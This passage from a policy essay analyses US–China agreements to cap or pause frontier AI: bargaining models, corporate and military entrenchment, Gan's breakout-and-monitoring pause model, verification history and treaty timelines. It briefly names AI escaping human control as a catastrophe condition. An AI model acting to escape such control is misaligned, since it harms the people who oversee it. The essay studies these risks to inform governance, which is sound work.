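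In the earlier 100-unit example, raising the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 40 per cent would double the bargaining range from 20 units to 40, but only if the agreement could remove the added danger. If that danger came from people the agreement could not reach, the range would stay at 20 units. Diffusion could therefore widen the window temporarily, while more governments feel vulnerable but dangerous projects still need thousands of chips. The non-proliferation bargain was helped by the fact that making a bomb remained difficult for decades after 1968. At the threefold rate, however, an AI project that needs 10,000 chips would need fewer than 1,000 about two years later.

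## How entrenched advantages close a window

Those who are ahead in advanced AI may become unwilling to give anything up, which can make an agreement impossible even while the technology still needs huge data centres that inspectors could easily find. Companies and their investors have more money at stake each year, armed forces reorganise around AI, and politicians promise that their country will win. There is evidence for all three in 2026. A lead so large that one country no longer needs anyone's consent is still only a forecast.

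### Companies and investors

A limit on AI would cost its developers far more today than it would have a few years ago. The finances of Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, are unusually public because it sold shares on the stock market in November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (Dina, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, 2026). By the end of October its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). It had also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.

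Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion, about half of that sum, by the end of 2030. That is roughly $108 billion a year, a third more than its current revenue, so it has to keep growing to pay for the computing it has ordered. It can, however, draw on its cash, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put at $131 billion before the share sale. The sale raised about $79 billion more, from 956 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026).

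A cap on training would still let Anthropic sell its existing models, so it would mainly threaten the company's future growth, which is most of what investors are paying for. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion, more than 18 times its annual revenue. According to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the shares for small investors. As more voters own such shares, politicians risk more by signing a treaty that would lower the share price.

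In the earlier 100-unit example, two states had 20 units to bargain over. If restraining its companies made one government lose 12 units in votes and donations, and the other lose 10, their combined loss of 22 would leave no terms that both would sign, even though a deal would make both countries safer. Ferguson reports that Leading the Future, a political fund supported by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in a year to oppose AI rules. But money alone does not decide policy. Ferguson also cites a poll in which 76 per cent of Americans wanted AI regulated, and notes that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects in 2025.

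Companies don't always oppose limits, either, as DuPont showed when it changed sides over ozone. In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filings for its share sale that the company would do most of this slowing down only if the whole industry did, although Amodei has since announced that it will delay training its next model by at least six weeks. A company that wants to slow down but fears falling behind its competitors has a good reason to support a binding agreement.

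Anthropic told investors that both the dangers of AI and efforts to reduce them could hurt its business. It warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that tighter Western regulation could let competitors elsewhere grow faster (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*) and that its views on safety could provoke a political backlash (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

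### Armed forces and intelligence services

An army that starts to use AI can at first go back to its old methods. After a few years it may have retrained its officers, cut the staff who used to do the work and written war plans that assume AI will be available. Giving up AI would then leave the army weaker than if it had never adopted the technology. The United States relied on the atomic bomb in place of troops after 1945, with a similar effect.

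The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests how firmly a government may resist limits on its use of AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A month earlier, a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's statements. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case.

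A government that will not let Anthropic, an American supplier, set two limits on military use of its AI seems unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into its military data centres. But the dispute is weak evidence that the armed forces already depend on AI. It may even suggest the opposite, since the Pentagon was willing to penalise one of the leading suppliers. The government may also have objected less to the limits than to a company setting them. AsiaOne reported that Trump and Xi reached an understanding in November about human involvement in military decisions, which is close to one of Anthropic's requests. But two presidents can reinterpret a general understanding much more easily than a supplier's contract.

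### Public promises to win

A leader who has promised victory suffers politically for accepting a draw. In the legislative framework it published in March 2026, which Ferguson quotes, the White House referred to a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance" and asked Congress not to create a federal AI regulator. In May, Trump postponed an order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of new models, saying that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. In June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release. A president who hesitates over a voluntary review because of the race with China would find a binding treaty with China much harder to accept.

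China's government has publicly defended its right to develop AI, which is different from promising to win. When American executives called for a slowdown in September, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, replied that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. He called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the ministry was also answering Amodei's call for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities. Beijing has said it objects to a freeze that keeps China behind, which leaves room for equal limits.

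Governments can reverse their public positions, and the United States and China have both softened theirs a little. In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and talked about superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). "Dominance" is also vague enough that a president could present a favourable treaty as a victory.

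Policies may be harder to undo than speeches. The United States tightened restrictions on AI chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought this would test the improved relationship. Such restrictions also give Chinese chipmakers customers they could lose if US chip sales resumed, so some Chinese companies may come to prefer the dispute to a settlement.

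### A lead that keeps growing

The most extreme forecast is that AI will speed up its own development until the leading country can ignore everyone else. As development speeds up, a lead that stays the same in months can become a much larger lead in capability. If capability doubles every year, a country seven months ahead has systems about 1.5 times as capable as its follower's. If capability doubles every two months, the leader's systems are more than 11 times as capable.

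Companies are trying to gain an entrenched advantage. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's main business plan is to build AI that improves AI, and the company expects to lose to its competitors if it fails. But for a country to escape the need for agreement, its rivals would also have to be unable to keep up by copying models or smuggling chips. The leading country would have to use its better AI to overpower a nuclear-armed rival before that rival attacked its data centres, and it would have to keep control of its own AI. So far there is little sign of a widening national lead, since Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind US models on average since 2023.

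If the forecast came true, the leader would have almost no reason to bargain, but its lead would also let it slow down without a treaty. The closing of the window would then hurt the follower most, because it would have to rely on the leader's goodwill.

### How an agreement can entrench an order

A treaty can also make an advantage hard to undo. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still recognizes only its original five nuclear states. Finke points out that the United Nations Charter contains no terms for ending it. Amendments to the Charter take effect only if all five permanent members of the Security Council ratify them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that does not mention withdrawal, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

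An AI agreement would benefit some groups. For example, a cap on training would protect companies that had already reached it from newcomers with more money. Finke warns that people who gain from the limits might work to preserve them even after AI had become safe. If the limits were set to end once governments had created a joint global AI project, the project might become more powerful than any one member. If the limits could end only after a particular country joined, that country could keep them in force by staying out.

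Advocates of a cap want some of this durability, because a cap that the next government could easily discard wouldn't protect anyone for long. But the same durability would also preserve a cap set at the wrong level, or a division of power that most countries had come to resent.

### Why permanent terms are hard to agree

Durable terms may also be harder to negotiate. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models two states that first choose between two deals and then have to keep the one they chose. Both states prefer either deal to none, but each favours a different one. They hold out, losing something every day, until one gives way. Once the deal begins, each could gain briefly by cheating before the other noticed.

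Earlier theorists argued that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because a state that cheats risks losing years of benefits. Fearon accepted this, but found that the same concern for the future makes states bargain harder. Better terms bring a state slightly larger benefits every year, so the longer the terms will last, the more it will endure to get them.

In the model, if neither side gives way at once, the average delay is

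(x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x and y are what the first state would receive each year under the deal it prefers and the deal it likes less. The second state receives whatever remains of one unit. The yearly costs of having no agreement are c₁ and c₂, and r is the rate at which the states discount future benefits. In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, each state loses 5 units a year without a deal, and r is 10 per cent. The average delay is one year. At 5 per cent it would be two years, and at 1 per cent it would be ten.

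Fearon found a similar effect when the gains from cooperation will disappear on a known date. The sooner that date, the sooner states tend to settle. A settlement presented as the permanent constitution for a world with advanced AI could therefore be the hardest kind to reach. While governments held out for better terms, the race would continue, and companies and armed forces would have more time to entrench themselves.

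The model allows only two deals, whereas real governments can offer compromises. Fearon acknowledged that theory is unclear about delay when compromise is possible, and he predicted long standoffs only in some cases. Complex issues and domestic divisions can also cause delay.

### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the nuclear ban treaty of 2017. None specifies conditions under which its purpose would be met and it would end. Some expire on a fixed date, and most let a state leave early, often on the grounds that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The omission matters more for AI because most proposed limits are meant to gain time and then end.

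Good conditions for raising a cap are hard to write. A panel of experts could judge whether AI had become safe, but governments might weigh the dangers differently and resent being bound by its verdict. Governments could instead wait for a period without AI accidents, which would be easier to check. But a good record with weaker systems is little evidence that stronger ones are safe, and somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause accidents on purpose.

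Finke therefore recommends imposing the cap immediately and leaving the conditions for later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The signatories would have to accept those conditions. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

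In extraordinary circumstances, a signatory could withdraw earlier by giving four months' notice. Finke intends this for a case where a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory could be free of the limits by the time the outsider was ready to train. Finke would leave this clause out if no outsider could build frontier AI.

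This plan would spare governments from deciding now what makes advanced AI safe, and would assure the follower that the first terms were not final. It should also lower the stakes of the negotiation. If one set of terms is worth a unit a year more to a state than another, getting the better terms is worth at most 5 units in a five-year deal, compared with 20 in a permanent deal if future benefits are discounted at 5 per cent a year.

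That advantage would largely disappear if governments expected to renew the agreement on the same terms, because they would then fight over the first five years almost as hard as over a permanent agreement. Finke also acknowledges that an expiry date gives companies time to prepare for a new race and lobbyists a date to organise around. A government that wanted to race could also refuse to extend the agreement.

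The cap might also need to fall. If requirements fell to a third each year, as in the earlier example, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 after five years. A body that could only propose raising the cap could do little about this.

### Settling early or keeping terms open

The best reason to reach an agreement early is that resistance is likely to grow. Anthropic's computing commitments run well beyond 2030, and each year of military use makes AI harder to give up. By the time the danger is better understood, the people who would have to accept limits may be able to block them.

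The best reason to keep terms revisable is that nobody knows what level of AI will be safe or how much compute will be needed to reach it, so early terms will probably contain mistakes. The ozone treaty worked well partly because governments could tighten it, although the problem they faced developed much more slowly.

Brennan and Buchanan's veil of uncertainty seems to favour permanent rules, since governments find it harder to predict whom a long-lasting rule will help. Fearon's result favours shorter terms because the states in his model already know which deal they prefer. Both arguments can apply to different parts of the same agreement. Governments might accept a lasting right to inspect data centres while it is unclear who will gain most from it. The level of the cap and each country's share of the chips have obvious winners and losers, so shorter terms would suit them better.

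Revisable terms still need a rule for what happens when governments cannot agree on a revision. If the old terms lapse, as they would under Finke's plan, a country that expects to win a race can gain by stalling. If the old terms stay in force, the country they already favour can gain by stalling instead. A cap that rose slowly on a published schedule, unless governments agreed to change it, would give both countries less reason to stall, but it would rise even if AI had not become safer.

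## How long a signed agreement can hold

Even with a good rule for revising the terms, an agreement lasts only while each government prefers keeping it to secretly breaking it. That preference can weaken as chips accumulate. Gan models this problem for two countries that pause development of their most capable AI when the leader is six months ahead. Both continue to study how to make AI safe, but either could secretly resume development.

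### Why a six-month lead can give twelve months

If the leader stops and the follower carries on, the follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader's work through diffusion. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. The time the follower needs to catch up is

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, with u = δG ÷ a

where G is the capability gap, a is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. The ratio u compares the two sources of progress at the moment the leader stops.

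Suppose the follower is 29.4 units behind, gains 1 unit a month from its own research and closes 13.3 per cent of the gap each month through diffusion. It would catch up in about 12 months. Diffusion adds 3.9 units in the first month, for a total gain of 4.9 units, and at that rate the follower would catch up in six months. But diffusion adds less as the gap shrinks, so the follower gains about 20 units in the first six months and needs another six to gain the last nine.

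The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. These figures imply that about 80 per cent of China's initial progress comes from diffusion, though nobody has measured that share directly. If China relied entirely on its own research, it would close a six-month lead in only six months.

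### When both countries would keep the pause

Gan gives each country the same four payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other country doesn't respond in time (T) | 3.2 |
| Both pause (C) | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other country breaks out | 0.6 |

These numbers come from a model in which survival is worth 1 unit to a country and full control of AI is worth another 4. The two countries share control equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 units from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each has a 90 per cent chance of getting 3 units (1 for survival and 2 for half of the control), minus 0.2, so its expected payoff is 2.5.

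Without monitoring, each country does better by breaking out, whatever the other does. Monitoring changes that because a country that detects a breakout in time can restart its own programme, leaving the cheat with the racing payoff of 1.0. Let m be the rate at which inspectors would discover a breakout, in findings per month, and w the response window in months. The chance of discovering a breakout in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A breakout stops being worthwhile when

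e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R

Rearranging this gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

m ≥ ξ ÷ w, with ξ = ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)]

Here ξ is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month response window, the countries need about 0.032 findings a month.

Pausing together is worth 1.5 units more to each country than racing, so neither will give up more than that for monitoring. Monitoring takes 27 units for each finding per month, so the highest rate they will accept is 0.056. The pause can hold only if the rate they need is no higher than this, which requires a response window of at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or 6.89 months when calculated from unrounded figures. This minimum is the critical window.

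Deterrence of this kind is weak. With a 12-month window, the minimum monitoring needed to make cheating no better than complying would have only a 32 per cent chance of discovering a breakout in time. A government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. To catch 90 per cent of breakouts in time, each country would have to spend 5.2 units, more than three times what the pause is worth to it. A government that would have to explain a missed breakout to its voters or its generals would probably want a much better chance of detection than the 32 per cent the model requires.

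### Why time runs out

During the pause, neither country improves its AI, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute. After two years the follower has 16 times as much compute and could do its own research four times as fast. In the simple formula, this cuts u from 3.9 to about 1 and the catch-up time from 12 months to about five. The full model, in which research also accelerates during the breakout, gives 5.74 months.

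| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring (limit 1.5) | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time falls below the critical window of 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter a breakout, but the burden of monitoring would outweigh the benefit of the pause. Comparing the two countries' AI capabilities would not reveal the change, because the follower would be exactly as far behind as on the first day.

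For the same reason, an inspection standard that is adequate at first can become inadequate. If inspectors need ten months to discover a breakout, they are fast enough at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower could catch up in 8.61 months, before inspectors discovered the breakout.

The effect of a pause this long depends on what happens afterwards. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month pause by both countries reduces the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 27 per cent, and a 24-month pause reduces it to 7 per cent. These figures assume that the first country to build AI better than the best human experts also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If the second country's programme continues and remains dangerous, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe.

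### What would buy more time

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The result for cheaper monitoring arises partly because the pause in the example is scheduled to end after 36 months. A breakout begun after month 31.8 would not have time to succeed before the leader restarted on schedule.

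For each month a country would need to restart its programme, the agreement can hold for about four months less. The main example assumes an instant restart, which seems optimistic, since engineers may have moved to other projects and a cautious government may want to check the evidence first. Keeping a stopped programme ready to restart quickly would therefore help the agreement last, although the other side might see this as preparation for a breakout.

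Under matched safety research, the follower does as much safety work as the leader, instead of learning about safety at half the leader's rate. Gan estimates that this would cut the remaining risk in a 36-month pause by about a third. In the payoffs, this lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Breaking out becomes less tempting, each country is willing to spend more on monitoring, and the critical window shrinks to 5.44 months. Inspecting the safety research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement would still last longer than in the main example if the total cost rose by less than 27 per cent.

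Negotiators could also require faster detection as the pause went on, or schedule an earlier restart. Finke proposes a five-year term, which is more than three times as long as the pause holds in the main example.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

A follower that has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for, so the pause can't hold even at the start. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and the pause could begin.

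Without diffusion, a pause could start only if the follower were at least 11.6 months behind with as much compute as the leader, 7.3 months behind with half as much, or 4.9 months behind with a quarter as much. China lags by an average of seven months and has far less compute, so it would probably meet this condition today. Plan A could make the condition harder to meet by narrowing the gap in both capability and compute.

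If the two countries' AI is equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is decisive, the pause can never hold. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress, the pause can hold until month 12.4, and if it takes 18 months, the pause can hold until month 22.8.

This seems to favour making an agreement while one country is far ahead, but a large lead can also shorten the pause. If the leader would win 55 per cent of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from a pause and is more tempted to break out, so the pause holds only until month 10.8. At 60 per cent, it ends at month 2.9. The model doesn't link the size of the lead to each country's share of control, so we can't use it to work out which effect would be stronger.

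### When answering a breakout is too dangerous

Monitoring deters a breakout only if the other country would restart racing. In the main example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. But that racing payoff is based on a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, much lower than the 80 per cent in the simulations.

At the risk levels used in the simulations, a leader that discovered a breakout at the start of the pause would do better to keep waiting, because joining the race would probably destroy both countries. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from breaking out. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and the leader's threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. The pause can then hold until month 10.4, when compute growth ends it.

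This agreement can hold only between an earliest and a latest date, and the earliest date is hard to reach. The safety research that makes the threat believable takes place during the pause, so both countries would have to pause for six months before either had a good reason to trust the other.

Less danger doesn't solve the problem either. If a full-speed race in the leading country carried a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the threat to restart it would be believable immediately, but the pause would be worth so little that it could hold only until month 0.1. Convincing governments that AI is dangerous therefore helps an agreement only until they become so frightened that they may not punish a violation by restarting the race.

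Forethought's Tom Davidson doubts that a government would carry out Plan A's punishment of destroying a cheater's data centres. If the United States cheated, China could either race with both countries' data centres intact or destroy the American ones and lose its own in return. To stop the Americans from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and the Americans might already have copied their new model somewhere safe. The fear of retaliation that discourages a first attack in nuclear deterrence would here discourage the victim from enforcing the agreement.

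### Which results depend on the numbers

If compute keeps growing during a pause and the follower can do any research of its own, its catch-up time must keep falling towards zero. If the value of the pause and the cost of monitoring also stay the same, monitoring must eventually cost too much, whatever the particular numbers are.

The date depends on chosen inputs. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of 27 is also illustrative. The speed of compute growth and the cost of monitoring affect the date most. The speed of AI progress has little effect. If AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to go from automating programming to surpassing the best experts, the date moves only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

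A more questionable assumption is that a country loses its position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the simulation, even a leader that ignored a breakout for all 36 months would be first to build AI better than the best experts, at month 39.6. The follower would pass the leader's frozen level but then have nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's speed. A breakout is therefore worth the risk only if the follower could use a temporary lead, perhaps through cyberattacks or new weapons. If only the final result mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat, and the pause could last longer.

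The model also keeps the payoffs the same throughout the pause, although governments change. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible. But a new government could just as easily value a pause less than the government that signed it did. The model also treats each date separately, so it leaves out the effects of foresight. Two governments that expected the pause to collapse in month 19 would probably value it less in month 12 and might start preparing for the race, so the pause could end sooner than the model predicts. On the other hand, countries that expected to renew the agreement many times would have more to lose by cheating.

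Finally, the model has only two countries. By Scher and colleagues' estimate, a third country could catch up at about the time the pause in the main example fails anyway. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that an agreement must control every place with enough capacity to violate it, and there would be more such places as compute requirements fell. Each new party would also be another country to monitor and, if necessary, respond to. Under Plan A, for example, the United States might have to rely on China to destroy European data centres that were out of its own reach.

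### What inspectors might learn

The monitoring cost in the model covers only people and equipment. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this expense is usually trivial compared with the cost of an arms race. Governments instead fear that inspectors will learn something useful for an attack. An agreement needs enough transparency to reveal cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side is tempted to exploit what it learns. Sometimes no level of transparency meets both requirements.

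Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. Checking limits on aircraft would have required inspectors in factories, because a plant that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain refused such inspections. It had promised to help defend France, and its officials feared that inspectors would find its military stores nearly empty.

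Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to bring down Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents on inspection teams. The Iraqi office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without also learning about his security. American officials concluded that Iraq still had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

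The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that better equipment can sometimes make it possible to verify an agreement without exposing secrets. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided that it could not accept them itself. The negotiators settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones. Monitoring devices in data centres would likewise have to detect banned AI activity without revealing the details of permitted work.

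Inspecting a commercial data centre may reveal little of military value, but inspecting one also used to design weapons may reveal a great deal. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran handled a similar difference by closely monitoring reactors and centrifuge plants and leaving out military bases. An AI agreement that left out military data centres might be easier to sign, but every chip inside them would be available for a breakout.

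Coe and Vaynman seem to contradict Gan when they argue that two rivals could always reach a deal, however quickly one of them could break out, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating. With perfect monitoring, the victim would see the breakout at once and respond exactly as it would have without an agreement, so signing would leave it no worse off. A shrinking response window can therefore end an agreement only if monitoring has some drawback. Exposing secrets could be enough, even if the equipment is cheap, because a shorter window requires more frequent and intrusive inspections, which reveal more. The agreement would still end eventually, but the date would depend on what inspectors might learn rather than on their budget.

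### What a cap on compute would change

In Gan's equations, if compute stops growing, the follower's catch-up time stays at about 15 months for the whole pause. Growing chip stocks would then no longer limit how long the agreement could last.

Slower compute growth would also help a pause last longer. In the main example, compute has grown about ninefold by the time the pause fails at month 18.9. According to Forethought, compute in Plan A's scenario grows between 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034 to 2040, compared with fourfold in the model. At those rates, a ninefold increase would take between three and nine years. Plan A's five-year pause therefore might or might not last its full term, even before allowing for the narrower gap between the two countries.

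But compute would already have grown roughly a hundredfold between about 2030 and 2033, and it would grow another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson calls this stock of chips dry tinder. The forecasters estimate that an intelligence explosion would run about five times as fast with ten times the compute, whereas Gan's square-root rule gives 3.2 times. On the forecasters' estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year with the compute available around 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. The AI Futures Project accepts that unused compute could make the end of an international agreement more dangerous, which is why Plan A includes the threat to destroy data centres.

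Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, which would ban new chip factories and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. This would leave less compute for anyone to misuse, but it has serious drawbacks. Software leaks to hidden projects much more easily than chips do. Adding compute is also probably a safer way to make AI more capable, because developers can keep using large models whose reasoning people can read, instead of switching to more efficient ones that reason in ways people can't follow.

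A cap on chips would still leave the pause exposed to new algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold, as much as two ordinary years of progress. Another such invention during a pause could shorten the response window with little warning. But a cap might also slow research on algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as partly a result of investment in compute. The model excludes the case people fear most, in which AI improves itself rapidly through software alone, so it can't show whether a cap would work then.

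Governments could go further and dismantle the chips they already have. A country that wanted to break out might then need a decade or more to rebuild its data centres and factories, according to Scher and colleagues. By comparison, the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme was meant to provide a year of warning. Scher and colleagues nevertheless chose to let countries keep their chips under inspection, so that people could go on using existing AI.

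The order in which governments act also matters. If they cap compute first and later need more, they can build it, though this takes time. If they let compute grow and later find that they can't detect or punish cheating quickly enough, they would have to destroy data centres and factories that their economies had come to depend on. Davidson would therefore start with the cap, although he is not sure which approach is safer.

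## How long an agreement takes to reach

Estimates of how long an agreement can hold start from the day it takes effect. Before then, governments have to negotiate a text, ratify it and set up a way to check compliance. A window is useful only if it stays open throughout these steps, which have taken more than 20 years for some treaties.

### Quick treaties and slow ones

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed or adopted | In force | Time to signature or adoption | Time to entry into force |
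|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl convention on early warning | April 1986 (the accident) | September 1986 | October 1986 | 5 months | 6 months |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 11 months | 21 months |
| Mine Ban Treaty | October 1996 | December 1997 | March 1999 | 14 months | 29 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not yet | 32 months | Over 32 years so far |
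| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 9 years | 12 years |
| Law of the Sea Convention | December 1973 | December 1982 | November 1994 | 9 years | 21 years |

The Mine Ban Treaty was agreed quickly because its supporters did not wait for the countries that objected. Earlier talks on landmines had worked by consensus, so any military power could block a ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to write a treaty outside those talks and sign it by the end of 1997, and 122 of them did. The United States, Russia and China did not join. The treaty saved lives without them, but a cap on AI training would achieve very little without the United States and China. The treaty has no permanent inspection body, and members report on their own stockpiles. Five countries that border Russia left the treaty in 2025 and 2026.

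More than 150 countries negotiated the Law of the Sea Convention, mostly by consensus. They treated fishing, navigation, seabed mining and other subjects as one package, so a dispute over one could hold up the rest. Collecting the required 60 ratifications took 11 years after signing, and the convention entered into force a year later.

START I, the treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, took just as long to negotiate even though it had only two parties. Soviet delegates broke off the talks in December 1983 because American missiles were arriving in Western Europe, and did not return until March 1985. The two sides then argued over American plans for missile defence and over how to count and inspect weapons. Soon after they signed, the Soviet Union broke up and left its long-range weapons in four countries, which delayed the treaty's entry into force by three years.

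Its successor, New START, took 11 months. By then the two governments had been inspecting each other's missile bases for about 15 years, and they could reuse many of START I's definitions and procedures. Other quick agreements also relied on years of earlier work that the table leaves out. Campaigners had been pressing for a landmine ban since 1992. Negotiators finished the partial test ban in under two weeks in 1963, after five years of on-and-off talks.

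A treaty can fail to take effect because too few countries ratify it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and two of them, the United States and China, never have. Its members built a worldwide network of sensors anyway, which has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

### The pace of AI

AI would change considerably even during a quick negotiation. The evaluation organisation METR tracks AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours.

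The table extends that trend and includes the earlier example of an AI project that needs 100,000 chips today and a third as many each following year.

| Length of negotiation | Doublings | Time horizon at the end | Chips the project would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.4 | 71 hours | 63,000 |
| 14 months | 3.9 | 400 hours, or 10 working weeks | 28,000 |
| 9 years | 30 | 29 billion hours | 5 |

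The nine-year figures are too extreme to use as a forecast, since 29 billion hours is about 15 million years of full-time work. But even if time horizons doubled half as fast, they would double 15 times in nine years, growing more than 30,000-fold. If governments negotiated at the pace of START I, they would be writing rules for a technology they could not foresee.

The shorter periods are more informative, although a longer period does not by itself close a window. A negotiation of 14 months would end while the project still needed a large data centre that inspectors could find, but the terms would have become looser by then. If the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, the cap of 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues propose would allow as much after 14 months as a cap of 3.6 × 10^24 would today.

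Negotiation is only part of the delay. Suppose the United States and China matched New START, with 11 months of talks and 10 months to ratify, and then needed one to two years to develop and install monitoring equipment, as Plan A forecasts. If they took these steps one after another, the agreement would be working after 33 to 45 months, or 9 to 12 doublings. If they began building the equipment on the first day of talks, that would fall to 21 to 24 months, or 6 to 7 doublings. If the equipment took five years, as the Oxford study of verification suggests for checks on what data centres compute, it would determine when the agreement started working, almost regardless of how fast the diplomats worked.

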